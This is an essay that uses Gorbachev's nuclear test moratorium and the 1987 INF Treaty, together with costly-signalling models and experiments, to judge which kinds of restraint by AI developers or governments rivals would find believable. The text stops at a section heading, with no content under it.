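# What Gorbachev's arms reductions suggest about credible signals of AI restraint

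## Reassurance between rivals and the five features of a believable signal

In international relations, reassurance is action meant to convince a rival that one does not intend to attack or exploit it. Mikhail Gorbachev became general secretary of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union in March 1985, and over the next four years he tried to reassure the United States that his country was less dangerous than Washington believed. He suspended nuclear tests, agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and announced deep cuts in the army. American officials dismissed some of these steps as propaganda but took others seriously, so the period offers evidence about which kinds of restraint a suspicious rival will believe.

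The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI). A government or company that wants to show restraint might cap the computing power that goes into any one model, open its data centres to inspectors, forgo military uses, or pause the training of new models. Its competitors then have to decide whether the restraint is real, and any that guess wrong may fall behind.

The main Soviet steps came in this order:

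- April 1985: a freeze on the deployment of SS-20 medium-range missiles in Europe
- August 1985: a moratorium on nuclear tests, which lasted until February 1987
- January 1986: a proposal to abolish nuclear weapons by the year 2000
- September 1986: acceptance of on-site inspection of military exercises, in the Stockholm Document
- December 1986: the release of the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile
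- December 1987: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with the United States
- May 1988: the start of the withdrawal from Afghanistan
- December 1988: the announcement, at the United Nations, of a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops

The test moratorium, the INF Treaty and the troop cut are useful to compare because the first was a temporary halt, the second a negotiated treaty and the third a unilateral reduction.

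### The security dilemma and costly signals

Suppose a state fears invasion and stations more tanks on its border. Its neighbour can't be sure the tanks are for defence, because tanks that can stop an invasion can usually also start one. The neighbour buys tanks of its own, which appears to confirm the first state's worries. Scholars call this a security dilemma, in which steps a state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so that they arm in turn. Uncertainty about intentions keeps the dilemma going. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, point out that if states fully knew each other's intentions, benign ones could cooperate safely, and only states with a genuine conflict of aims would compete.

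Scholars disagree about how serious the problem is. Offensive realists, such as the political scientist John Mearsheimer, hold that a state can almost never be confident of another's intentions and must therefore plan for the worst. Their critics reply that a state that arms against a benign neighbour makes an enemy of it, and that cooperating is less risky under many conditions. The central question is whether a benign state can do anything that a hostile one would not copy.

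Words are seldom a believable signal. A statement that sincere and insincere speakers can make equally easily is cheap talk, and it proves little. Any Soviet leader could declare that his country wanted peace, and one who was planning a war would have had at least as much reason to say so.

A costly signal is a statement or act whose consequences a hostile state would be less willing to accept than a benign one would. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, stresses that the signal must be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender, but that an honest sender need not suffer at all. The standard example is cutting an invasion force. A state that plans to invade loses the means to do it, while a state with no such plan loses much less.

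Yoder lists four kinds of military restraint that scholars have proposed as signals: cutting forces unilaterally, passing up chances for cheap expansion, signing arms control agreements, and choosing defensive weapons even where offensive ones would be more efficient. All four tend to leave even a sincere leader worse off, a drawback that threats can avoid. A leader who disbands divisions is immediately weaker against the rival and against third countries, whether or not he is sincere. By contrast, a leader who vows in public to defend a disputed province loses nothing if he means it, because the public punishes only leaders who back down. Leaders also can't easily rely on voters to hold them to a conciliatory promise. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. He concludes that reassurance is systematically harder than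 showing resolve, though possible under some conditions.

Offensive realists go further and point to what the literature calls a Goldilocks problem. If a signal is safe enough for a frightened benign state to send, a hostile state can send it too, as a deception. If it is too risky for a hostile state to fake, a frightened benign state will not dare to send it. They argue that signals both safe enough to send and risky enough to be believed hardly ever exist.

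### Kydd's two-round game

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a model in which that middle range always exists. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he found that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He had Gorbachev's case in mind, and he developed the model further in a 2005 book. Yoder and Haynes give a version with payoffs simple enough to work out the result by hand.

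Two states play two rounds. In each round both choose, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or defect. Each state is either benign, which means that it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its rival, or hostile, which means that it prefers to exploit. Each knows its own type and has only an estimate of the other's. The payoffs to a state in one round are these:

| Outcome | Benign state | Hostile state |
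|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects while the rival cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the rival defects | −1 | −1 |

The two columns differ only in their first two rows. Both types lose equally when a rival takes advantage of them, but only the hostile type would rather take advantage than cooperate. A hostile state that cooperates therefore gives up a chance to take advantage of its rival, which a benign state would not want to do anyway.

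The model has two more quantities, t and α (alpha). Trust, t, is the probability that the other state is benign, and for simplicity both states start with the same t. The weight α multiplies every payoff in the first round but none in the second. The first round matters a fifth as much as the second when α is 0.2, and twice as much when α is 2. Kydd's example, which Yoder quotes, is a trade treaty followed by a security treaty.

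In a single round with no signal, a benign state that expects other benign states to cooperate and hostile ones to defect gets 2t − (1 − t), or 3t − 1, by cooperating and t by defecting. It should therefore cooperate only if its trust, t, is at least one half. Below that level, two benign states will both defect out of fear of each other unless something first raises their trust.

The first round can do this if benign states cooperate in it and hostile states defect, because each state's move then reveals its type. If both states cooperated, each knows that the other is benign, and they cooperate again in the second round. Otherwise, both defect. Game theorists call this pattern a separating equilibrium if neither type would do better by departing from it.

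Take the hostile state first. If it defects at the start, it exploits a benign rival with probability t and then gets nothing more, since the rival now knows what it is. Its expected payoff is:

2tα

If it fakes cooperation instead, it meets a benign rival with probability t, collects α for mutual cooperation, and then collects 2 by exploiting that rival in the second round. With probability 1 − t it meets another hostile state and loses α. Its expected payoff is:

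t(α + 2) − (1 − t)α = 2tα + 2t − α

For a hostile state, defecting in the first round is at least as good as faking cooperation when the weight on that round, α, is at least 2t. Below that, the first round matters so little that a hostile state will cooperate in it to get the larger gain later.

A benign state that cooperates at the start gets 2α and then 2 if the rival is benign, and loses α if the rival is hostile:

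t(2α + 2) − (1 − t)α = 3tα + 2t − α

If a benign state defects, it gets α from a benign rival, but the rival then takes it for hostile and defects in the second round. Its expected payoff is tα. Cooperating is at least as good when 2t ≥ α(1 − 2t). If t is one half or more, this condition holds for any weight α. If t is below one half, it holds only when α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t), and above that limit a benign state finds the opening move too dangerous.

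For trust below one half, then, cooperation in the first round is a reliable sign of a benign state when

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

When t is one third, the floor for α is 2/3 and the ceiling is (2/3)/(1/3), or 2. At α = 1, inside the range, a benign state expects 2/3 from cooperating and 1/3 from defecting, so it cooperates. A hostile state expects 1/3 from faking and 2/3 from defecting, so it defects. At α = 0.4, the hostile state expects 0.53 from faking and 0.27 from defecting, so it fakes. At α = 3, the benign state expects 0.67 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it holds back. At the ceiling of α = 2, the benign state is indifferent, and Yoder and Haynes class that case as one in which nobody cooperates.

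The ceiling is above the floor for every t greater than zero, because it equals the floor divided by a number smaller than one. This is the basis for Kydd's claim, quoted by Yoder and Haynes, that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". A very suspicious pair has to start with a smaller signal. The floor falls along with trust because a hostile state that fakes good behaviour also takes a risk. When t is low, the other state is probably hostile too, so the faker would make its sacrifice without finding a state to exploit.

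The claim is weaker in practice than it sounds because the range also narrows as trust falls. It runs from 0.5 to 1 at t = 1/4, but only from 0.2 to 0.25 at t = 1/10. A benign state would then have to get its first step almost exactly right, which would require knowing how little the rival trusted it. The arithmetic also shows only that reassurance is possible, because the game has another equilibrium, at every level of trust and every weight, in which all states defect in both rounds. Kydd set this equilibrium aside as unrealistic for states with enough trust to gain from cooperating, and Yoder and Haynes follow him. A reader who doubts that judgment can accept the derivation and still expect rivals to keep defecting.

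The model also assumes conditions that real rivals have to work to establish. Each state sees the other's first move with certainty, neither can reverse its move before the second round begins, and both know how much the second round is worth. If the later stakes grow, a given first step is less convincing.

### The game in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested whether people behave as the model predicts. They ran the game at Purdue University with 321 subjects, almost all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. A computer paired the players at random and showed each player their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first round's weight was one of six values from 0.2 to 2. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 for mutual cooperation, 67 cents for exploiting a partner, 33 cents if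 both defected and nothing if only the partner defected. A hostile player earned $1 for exploiting a partner and 67 cents for mutual cooperation, and the other payoffs were the same. Between the rounds, the players learned what their partners had done, guessed their partners' types for a bonus of 50 cents, and stated how sure they were.

The results were in the direction Kydd's logic predicts. At the lowest stakes, benign players sent under 60% of all cooperative signals, so a partner could learn little from a cooperative opening. At the highest stakes, they sent nearly 85%. Players' trust in a cooperating partner also rose more when the stakes were higher. Hostile players' cooperation fell sharply between α = 0.2 and α = 0.4, whereas benign players cooperated at a roughly constant rate up to α = 0.6 and less often above that. Pairs of benign players reached mutual cooperation in the second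 round most often at intermediate stakes.

The levels of cooperation did not match the model's predictions. With all degrees of trust combined, second-round cooperation between benign players peaked at just over 40%, at α = 0.6. With high initial trust, it peaked at 54%. Under low trust, conflict between benign players occurred in 60 to 80% of cases even at intermediate stakes, from α = 0.4 to α = 1, although the model predicts that every benign pair succeeds at α = 0.8 and α = 1.

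Some of this was plain pessimism. Benign players defected 43.4% of the time in conditions where cooperating in the first round would have earned them more, given how other participants actually behaved. With high trust and α at 0.6, for example, cooperating earned an average of 91 cents and defecting 65. The benign players who defected also learned less from their partners' behavior. After a partner cooperated, their trust rose by 0.189 on a scale from zero to one, against 0.254 among those who had cooperated themselves, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, against 79%. Yoder and Haynes infer that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people and not, as offensive realists claim, a rational response to a world without a central authority. Either way, a state may find such people hard to reassure.

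Yoder and Haynes argue that the direction of the results from students should carry over to officials. If officials reason more carefully than undergraduates, they should follow the model's incentives at least as closely. But they might also come closer to the model's perfect scores, so the students' percentages are poor forecasts of what a government would do. Yoder and Haynes cite an earlier comparison in which undergraduates and military officers differed in their choices and in how they handled uncertainty, though they doubt how far it applies to a game as abstract as this one.

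The laboratory experiment also removed difficulties that governments face. Every player saw the partner's move and knew the odds that the partner was benign, whereas nobody in Washington in 1985 could have reliably estimated those odds for Gorbachev. Many benign pairs still fell into conflict, which suggests that knowing exactly what a rival has done is not enough to establish what the rival wants.

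### Four kinds of cost

In the model, α sets the cost of a signal, and the sender bears it all at once. Real steps differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether it can recover it. Since a 1997 article by the political scientist James Fearon, the field had treated two kinds of costly signal as standard, tying hands and sinking costs. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies signals by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the amount depends on what the sender does afterwards. This adds two more kinds, installment costs and reducible costs.

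*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the four kinds of signal to AI. The last column of the table gives one of the brief's examples for each kind.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
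| Sunk | At the outset | No | Large investments in facilities for testing and evaluation |
| Installment | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Accounting tools that track the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible | At the outset | Yes: the sender can offset the cost by keeping its word | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

Most real signals mix several kinds. Quek's example is an American nuclear base on an ally's soil. The money spent building it is a sunk cost, and the yearly expense and risk of running it are installment costs, which the sender can stop paying. Some installments are secure, as when closing the base would cost more than keeping it open. Others depend on the sender's willingness to continue, and Quek suggests that these may need the support of a public pledge, a form of tied hands. A promise to keep refraining from an activity belongs to this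 weaker group if the sender can resume it with little loss.

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over a piece of territory and judged whether it would carry out the threat. All four made the threat more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. That finding may not apply to promises of restraint, because threats and assurances work differently. Yoder gives a reason to expect reducible costs to be scarcer in reassurance. A state that buys weapons to back up a threat can use them if it has to fight, which offsets part of their cost, but a benign state that scraps weapons is more exposed for as long as it keeps its promise.

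CSET defines a costly signal by what the sender would lose if it backed down. This definition fits tying hands well but sunk costs badly, because the sender bears sunk costs whether or not it later backs down. The difference matters when a company presents a large safety budget as a commitment. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also cautions that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments. Gorbachev's signals passed between two states, but in AI the sender may be a firm, and a loss that seems heavy to its shareholders may seem trivial to a foreign defence ministry.

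### The five features and how to rate them

Signalling theory covers cost more fully than any other feature, but a rival judging a real step will want to know more than how costly it is. Four other features matter, and each corresponds to an assumption of Kydd's game or a difficulty raised in the wider literature. The table lists one question about each feature and describes three levels of answer.

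| Feature | Question | Strong | Partial | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | What does the sender give up or risk, in military, economic or domestic political terms? | Something that a hostile state would badly need | A real loss, but one that a hostile state could bear for a time | Words, or something the sender had no further use for |
| Irreversibility | How long and how visibly would the sender have to work to undo the step? | Years of work in plain view | Months, or work that the sender could partly hide | Days or weeks, or a single order |
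| Verifiability | How well can the rival check that the sender took the step and is keeping to it? | The rival can confirm both, by its own means or by agreed inspection | The rival can confirm part of it, or only after a delay | The rival has to take the sender's word |
| Asymmetry | Does the sender give up more than it asks for, especially where it is ahead? | Much more, in a field where it leads | Somewhat more, or more in a field where it has no lead | No more than it asks for, or less |
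| Consistency with domestic change | Does the step fit other changes inside the sender's country that would be hard to stage? | It fits several, and some of them carry risks for the leadership | It fits a few, which are recent or easy to reverse | It stands alone, or conflicts with what is happening at home |

A signal's credibility depends on how much a hostile sender would lose by sending it, for the reason Yoder gives. An army that scraps ten thousand obsolete tanks may lose nothing it would have used in an attack. Even a sacrifice that hurts the sender can fail to be a believable signal. A government might ruin a popular industry as a gesture, but a hostile government that did not care about the industry could do the same.

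Irreversibility corresponds to the model's rule that nobody can take back the first move. In practice, a state can rehire soldiers, rebuild missiles or resume a programme. Its rival worries about breakout, which means leaving a limit quickly enough to gain an advantage before the rival can respond. That danger is smaller when rebuilding takes longer and is easier to see. Two years of rebuilding underground may alarm a rival more than six months of rebuilding in view of satellites.

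In the game, each state learns for certain what the other has done. Verifiability is the degree to which this is true in practice, and it covers both whether the sender took the step and whether the sender is keeping to it. Witnesses can confirm that a missile was destroyed, but only continuing checks can establish whether others remain in a warehouse.

The case for asymmetry comes from arms control. Yoder argues that an agreement reveals something about the sender's aims only if it favours the receiver, because a hostile state would also sign one that improved its own relative position. A proposal that both sides stop where they are may look fair but still suit a side that is ahead or has just finished its own programme. Yoder also notes that giving up more than it gets makes a state easier to exploit afterwards, so a benign state may refuse such an agreement.

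Consistency with domestic change matters because real governments have many aims, and one act can serve several of them. The game leaves this out by treating each state as simply benign or hostile. Yoder's example is China's push for control in the South China Sea, which could reflect an interest in natural resources, regional military power, control of sea trade or national identity. The United States has much more reason to worry about some of these aims than others, but the visible behaviour would be much the same. Restraint can be ambiguous too. A government may cut its army because its aims have changed, or because it needs the money for a better army later. Other changes at home can help an observer tell which. Yoder and Haynes mention Kydd's idea that a leadership that preaches peace to its own public may create an audience that will punish it for aggression. A leadership cannot easily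 control the domestic consequences of such changes, so using them as a disguise is risky.

A stronger rating is not always better for the sender. Large, lasting and one-sided concessions are harder to fake, but they also push a fearful benign state toward the ceiling in Kydd's game, where the concession becomes too dangerous to make. Verification can be an exception when inspection lets the rival see more without weakening the sender, though inspectors may also learn things the sender has good reason to keep secret.

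The ratings are judgements, and two careful readers of the same evidence could rate a step one level apart. The five ratings should not be added into a score, because a step rated high on cost does little to reassure anyone if nobody abroad can confirm that cost. Each rating of a Soviet step has to rest on what American officials could find out when Moscow acted. Evidence that emerged from the archives after 1991 can show whether those officials were right, but it did not affect what they believed at the time.

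## The Soviet nuclear test moratorium, 1985–1987

On 29 July 1985, less than five months after taking power, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear explosions. The halt would begin on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and last until 1 January 1986, or longer if the United States also stopped testing. The Soviet envoy sent the text to the United Nations the next day (Safronchuk, 1985, *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative*).

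Gorbachev extended the halt three times, although the United States went on testing. The last extension, in August 1986, ran to 1 January 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986), he called the decision "as much political as military" in his televised speech and admitted that Soviet citizens had written to him in alarm about the country's security.

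By December 1986 senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, wanted to test again. Their secret memorandum, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986, Wilson Center archive), counted 23 American tests since the halt began and warned that holding back any longer "might cause harm to our security". It recommended waiting to resume until the first American test of 1987, to keep up the pressure on Washington. The public statement ten days later put the American total at 24, four of them unannounced (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, after almost nineteen months. That date comes from *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987), a talk by a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental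 group.

### Why Washington refused

Within a day of Gorbachev's announcement, the State Department had cabled its embassies arguments to use against the moratorium (Reagan Library, *Nuclear* folder). American officials had detected several Soviet tests in the previous week, and they alleged that Moscow had sped up its programme so that it could stop for five months "without real cost". They argued that it could then abandon the moratorium and test on an accelerated schedule, as it had in 1961. According to a White House statement of December 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985), the Soviet Union ended that earlier moratorium with some 40 explosions in several weeks. The State Department also accused Moscow of deploying more SS-20 missiles after declaring freezes on them in 1983 and 1985.

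The alleged burst of tests is hard to confirm. The officials gave no totals, and they called the acceleration only "apparent" in a letter they drafted that August for President Ronald Reagan to send to Gorbachev. The draft is in the Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (4)* (1985), a folder from the files of Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs. Even if Moscow hurried its tests, that would better explain how it could go without testing for the first five months than for the following fourteen. The forecast of a breakout looks even weaker. In their December 1986 memorandum, the Soviet officials planned about as many tests for 1987 as before the moratorium, because they wanted to keep the political credit the halt had earned.

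The other public objection was that nobody could verify a ban. Seismometers outside the Soviet Union could detect most underground explosions, as *Time* noted that winter, but small or muffled ones were harder to pick up. *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, by the seismologists Sykes and Evernden (1982), argued that networks of instruments could monitor a total ban even if a country took extreme measures to hide its tests. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, by researchers at the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, concluded that extensive networks inside the Soviet Union were necessary and that even these could not identify every explosion. It left the acceptable level of risk to political and military judgement. The administration was therefore right that it could not be certain of catching every test, though that is a demanding standard for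 verification.

Verification was probably not the deciding issue. In August 1982, three years before the moratorium, Reagan signed a secret directive that ruled out both a comprehensive test ban and new talks about one. The directive, which is in the same Reagan Library folder, cited doubts about monitoring but added that "even assuming Soviet compliance" a ban might favour the Soviet Union. Two weeks after Gorbachev's announcement, National Security Council staff wrote that moratoria affected American nuclear forces "asymmetrically and adversely".

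Officials said much the same in public. Reagan told reporters in August 1985 that the United States would join a permanent ban only after it had caught up with Moscow, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* (1985). The administration also had weapons to develop, and in December 1985 it exploded a device in Nevada that was meant to turn a nuclear blast into a beam of X-rays, as part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The reluctance continued under President George H. W. Bush. In 1990 the Senate approved two older treaties limiting the size of tests, after negotiators had added extensive verification rules. Bush's administration still wanted an undefined waiting period before it would consider further limits, as van der Vink and Paine recorded.

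On 29 July 1985 Washington made its own offer, inviting Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American nuclear explosion with any equipment they liked. Officials denied that this was a hasty reply to Gorbachev, and the record supports them. On 18 July, Matlock (1985) mentioned in *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev* that the State Department was already preparing the invitation. But the offer concerned the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited tests to 150 kilotons (the force of 150,000 tons of TNT) and had not yet been ratified by the Senate. Measuring a large, announced explosion would not help anyone detect small, secret tests. The White House itself described the matter as "quite separate from that of a moratorium".

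### The seismometers near Semipalatinsk

To address the objection about verification, Gorbachev wrote to Reagan on 5 December 1985 that American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to resolve questions about cheating if the United States joined the moratorium. Time reported that the offer had more effect on the administration than the moratorium itself. Reagan replied with a conciliatory letter proposing that experts from both sides meet, though he was still not eager for a total ban, even if it could be verified.

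In May 1986 the NRDC, with neither government in the lead, proposed to the Soviet Academy of Sciences that American and Soviet scientists jointly run seismic stations around each country's main test site. The two organisations signed an agreement within a week. The American team set up the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July, and by the end of August three were working, each about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk. The Soviet Union had not previously allowed foreign scientists with recording equipment so close to a nuclear test site, and it did so more than a year before the INF Treaty brought in official inspectors.

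A seismometer records ground motion, and seismologists use the pattern of waves to tell an explosion from an earthquake and to estimate its size. The stations could do three useful things:

- They measured the background noise, which determines how small an explosion an instrument can detect.
- They recorded earthquakes and industrial blasts, which helped to establish how well waves travel through the region.
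- They recorded American tests in Nevada, which helped to correct estimates of how large Soviet tests had been.

The correction mattered because the Reagan administration had accused Moscow of probably exceeding the 150-kiloton limit. The rock deep under the Kazakh site absorbs less of a seismic wave than the rock under Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looks larger from a distance than an equal American one. A wave weakens by the same amount in either direction between Nevada and Kazakhstan, so recordings of American tests, whose true size Washington knew, could reveal the error. Cochran was an open critic of the administration, but the method does not depend on his politics. He reported that the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

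The stations were much more limited as a check on the moratorium. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) promised instruments that could detect explosions of a few tons on the test site. Those instruments were meant for boreholes up to 100 metres deep, and the teams were still installing them in the spring of 1987, after Soviet testing had resumed. During the moratorium, the teams had only simpler surface seismometers. Three stations around one site also could not cover a country the size of the Soviet Union. Cochran cited an estimate that monitoring a ban on tests above one kiloton would take 40 stations, 25 of them in the Soviet Union. Once testing resumed, Soviet officers shut the stations down around the time of each explosion, and delays in restarting them kept the stations off for about half the time.

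The project impressed Congress more than the administration. According to the NRDC, several influential moderates in the House of Representatives thought it might mark a change in Soviet attitudes to verification. On 8 August 1986 the House voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. Negotiators dropped the measure in talks with the Senate, just before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland that October. The NRDC had an interest in claiming influence, and many House members may already have wanted a test ban.

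Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, publicly criticised the project. The administration would not let visiting Soviet seismologists see the matching sites around the Nevada test range unless they first watched an American explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred device for measuring large tests. The NRDC also reported that some people in the executive branch quietly helped, so officials were not unanimous in opposing the project. The Los Angeles Times' *It's Encouraging* noted that Moscow approved the stations shortly before the two governments agreed to discuss verification, but the timing alone does not show that one led to the other. When the governments agreed on joint experiments in December 1987, Moscow gave way by dropping its political objections to CORRTEX, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System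 Tests*.

### How the moratorium rates

Some of the ratings below change over time, because a halt of nineteen months was a different signal from a halt of five.

| Feature | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Weak at first, later partial | A hurried test series could cover five months, but hardly nineteen while the rival kept testing |
| Irreversibility | Weak | The test site and the weapons laboratories remained, and one order could restart the programme |
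| Verifiability | Partial | Outside instruments could detect most explosions, but could not rule out small or muffled ones |
| Asymmetry | Weak as an offer, partial in practice | Moscow asked for an equal halt, but kept to its own half alone |
| Consistency with domestic change | Weak at first, partial by the end of 1986 | Gorbachev was new in 1985, and Sakharov's release came only in December 1986 |

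The moratorium's clearest failure as a signal was that it could easily be reversed. The Wilson Center's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee Resolution* (1986), a draft order to end the moratorium, gave the defence ministry and a state commission one week to propose tests for 1987. In Quek's terms, the moratorium carried an installment cost, which Moscow could stop incurring at will. A pause in AI training has the same weakness if the computers and staff stay in place.

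A hostile Soviet leadership could have sent the same signal in August 1985. It could have finished a round of tests, stopped for five months, gained publicity, and resumed if the United States did not join. If the United States did join, such a leadership would have done even better, because American officials believed that an equal halt would hurt their own forces more than Soviet ones. In Kydd's game, a hostile state gives something up by cooperating in the first round, but here it might have come out ahead. Restarting could also have been harder for Washington than for Moscow, because after the House vote of 1986, a president who had stopped testing could not have counted on Congress to fund more tests.

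Soviet domestic life also offered little to suggest a different reading of the moratorium. Suzanne Massie, an American writer who knew the country well, told Reagan in August 1985 that she had never seen such a change of mood there, but that it was too soon to know whether it would last. "History dictates skepticism," she wrote. Matlock thought Gorbachev's real problem was whether the weak Soviet economy could stand an unusually large rise in military spending. A leader in that position might want a pause in the arms race whatever his long-term aims.

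### Unbelieved or unwelcome

There is a serious case that this judgement is too harsh. On this view, the moratorium harmed the Soviet military considerably, and Washington rejected it because it did not want a test ban, whoever proposed it. The Soviet memorandum of December 1986 supports the first claim. Americans would never read it, so its signatories had no reason to invent a danger for them. But the signatories wanted to resume testing, so they may have exaggerated. They were also pleased with the political results. Earlier that year, in *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), the party leadership had approved the seismic stations and told its propaganda department to publicise them. The publicity does not prove the restraint was false, because a sincere government would also want credit.

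The second part of the case has firmer evidence, and it requires distinguishing two ways a signal can fail. A signal can be disbelieved, because the receiver doubts what it implies about the sender's intentions, or unwelcome, because the receiver does not want what the sender is asking for, whether or not the sender is sincere. The moratorium was both a signal about Soviet intentions and a request that the United States stop testing, and American officials could reject the request without deciding what the signal meant.

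For this reason, the refusal is poor evidence that the signal was weak. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 95% chance officials would refuse if they doubted Gorbachev and a 90% chance if they believed him. An observer who initially thought doubt and belief equally likely should raise the probability of doubt only from 50% to about 51% (0.95 divided by 1.85) after learning of the refusal. The 1982 directive suggests that the two chances of refusal were in fact close, because Reagan had ruled out a ban even if Moscow complied.

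Officials' private remarks are better evidence of disbelief. In a confidential cable, the American embassy in Moscow called the announcement a "public relations effort" timed for the Hiroshima anniversary and two international meetings. Reagan's staff prepared him to tell Massie privately that the Soviets seemed more interested in propaganda than in negotiating. These remarks suggest that the doubts were genuine, though people who already opposed a ban had little reason to question their doubts. Some officials still saw an opening. In a letter prepared that August for the Soviet foreign minister, Secretary of State George Shultz proposed using the "momentum" of both countries' initiatives to exchange visits to test sites and, if these went well, to negotiate a lower limit on the size of tests.

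## The INF Treaty of 1987 and its on-site inspections

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with the launchers, and banned them from making, testing or owning such missiles again. Weapons on ships, submarines and aircraft were exempt. The main missiles covered were the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile that could reach all of Western Europe, and the Pershing II and cruise missiles that the United States had begun deploying there in 1983 in response. The treaty came into force on 1 June 1988 and gave each side three years to destroy its missiles.

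### Who gave up more

The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The gap in warheads was even wider, because each SS-20 carried three.

| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles (1,000–5,500 km) | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range missiles (500–1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| All missiles destroyed | 1,846 | 846 |
| Warheads they could have carried | 3,154 | 846 |

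The missile figures come from Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. The last row counts three warheads for each of the 654 SS-20s and one for every other missile, which overstates the number in service because many missiles were in storage. In *The Washington Summit*, the Los Angeles Times counted only deployed missiles and put the total for both countries at 1,939 warheads. The United States had 364 of these, one per missile, which leaves 1,575 for the Soviet Union. By either count, the Soviet Union gave up about four warheads for every American one.

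Moscow reached these terms by dropping one demand after another, as the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* recounts. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the planned American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and two older types. Soviet negotiators wanted a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft for each side, with British and French nuclear forces included in the Western total, and they walked out when the American deployments began. At the Iceland summit in October 1986, the two leaders agreed on 100 warheads each, none of them in Europe, but the wider talks collapsed over Reagan's missile shield. Gorbachev separated the missiles from that dispute in February 1987. In July he agreed to give up the remaining SS-20s in Asia and all shorter-range missiles, of which the United States had deployed none. He also included the SS-23,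 although Soviet officials put its range at about 400 kilometres, below the treaty's minimum.

Some of these concessions were less of a sacrifice than the totals suggest. The Soviet missiles included 155 ageing SS-4s and SS-5s and 80 cruise missiles that had never entered service. The trade also favoured Moscow geographically, because the Pershing II could hit important targets in the Soviet Union within minutes, while the SS-20 could reach no part of the United States except Alaska. Even a hostile Soviet leader might have traded many missiles aimed at America's allies for the removal of a smaller number aimed at his own country. Supporters of the American deployments could therefore argue that pressure had produced the treaty and that Soviet aims had not changed. The numbers alone cannot settle that argument, but they do show that Moscow was not offering an equal halt to protect a lead.

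### What destruction left behind

The treaty's elimination rules were meant to make repair impossible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* sets them out for each type of weapon. Soviet crews had to blow up an SS-20 inside its launch canister or burn its stages, and then crush the front section. They had to cut the launching mechanism in two, away from its assembly joints, and saw at least 78 centimetres off the back of the vehicle that carried it. They also had to demolish the fixed launcher shelters at the bases and leave the ruins visible to satellites for six months or until inspectors came. In the first six months, each side could instead destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them unarmed, and the Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s this way.

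The nuclear warheads survived, since crews could remove the warhead device and guidance system before a missile reached the destruction site, and the treaty did not require either side to count or dismantle warheads. The missile designs and the engineers remained too. The Votkinsk plant in the Urals, which had assembled the SS-20, kept making the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile with a similar first stage. Some SS-20 bases became SS-25 bases, and the SS-25, though built to reach the United States, could also be aimed at Europe.

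The original SS-20 programme, which began in the second half of the 1970s and had produced 654 missiles by 1988, gives a rough idea of how long rebuilding would have taken. With the Votkinsk plant still working, the Soviet Union might have built a few new missiles within months, but a force of several hundred would probably have taken years and required new launchers, bases and trained crews. The treaty allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, so the Soviet Union could have left the treaty much faster than it could have rebuilt the force.

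Physically destroying the missiles secured about three decades of restraint, and the ban outlasted the Soviet Union before eventually failing. The United States accused Russia of breaking it with a new cruise missile, the 9M729, and the treaty ended in 2019, according to a later update to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017).

### From Stockholm to Votkinsk

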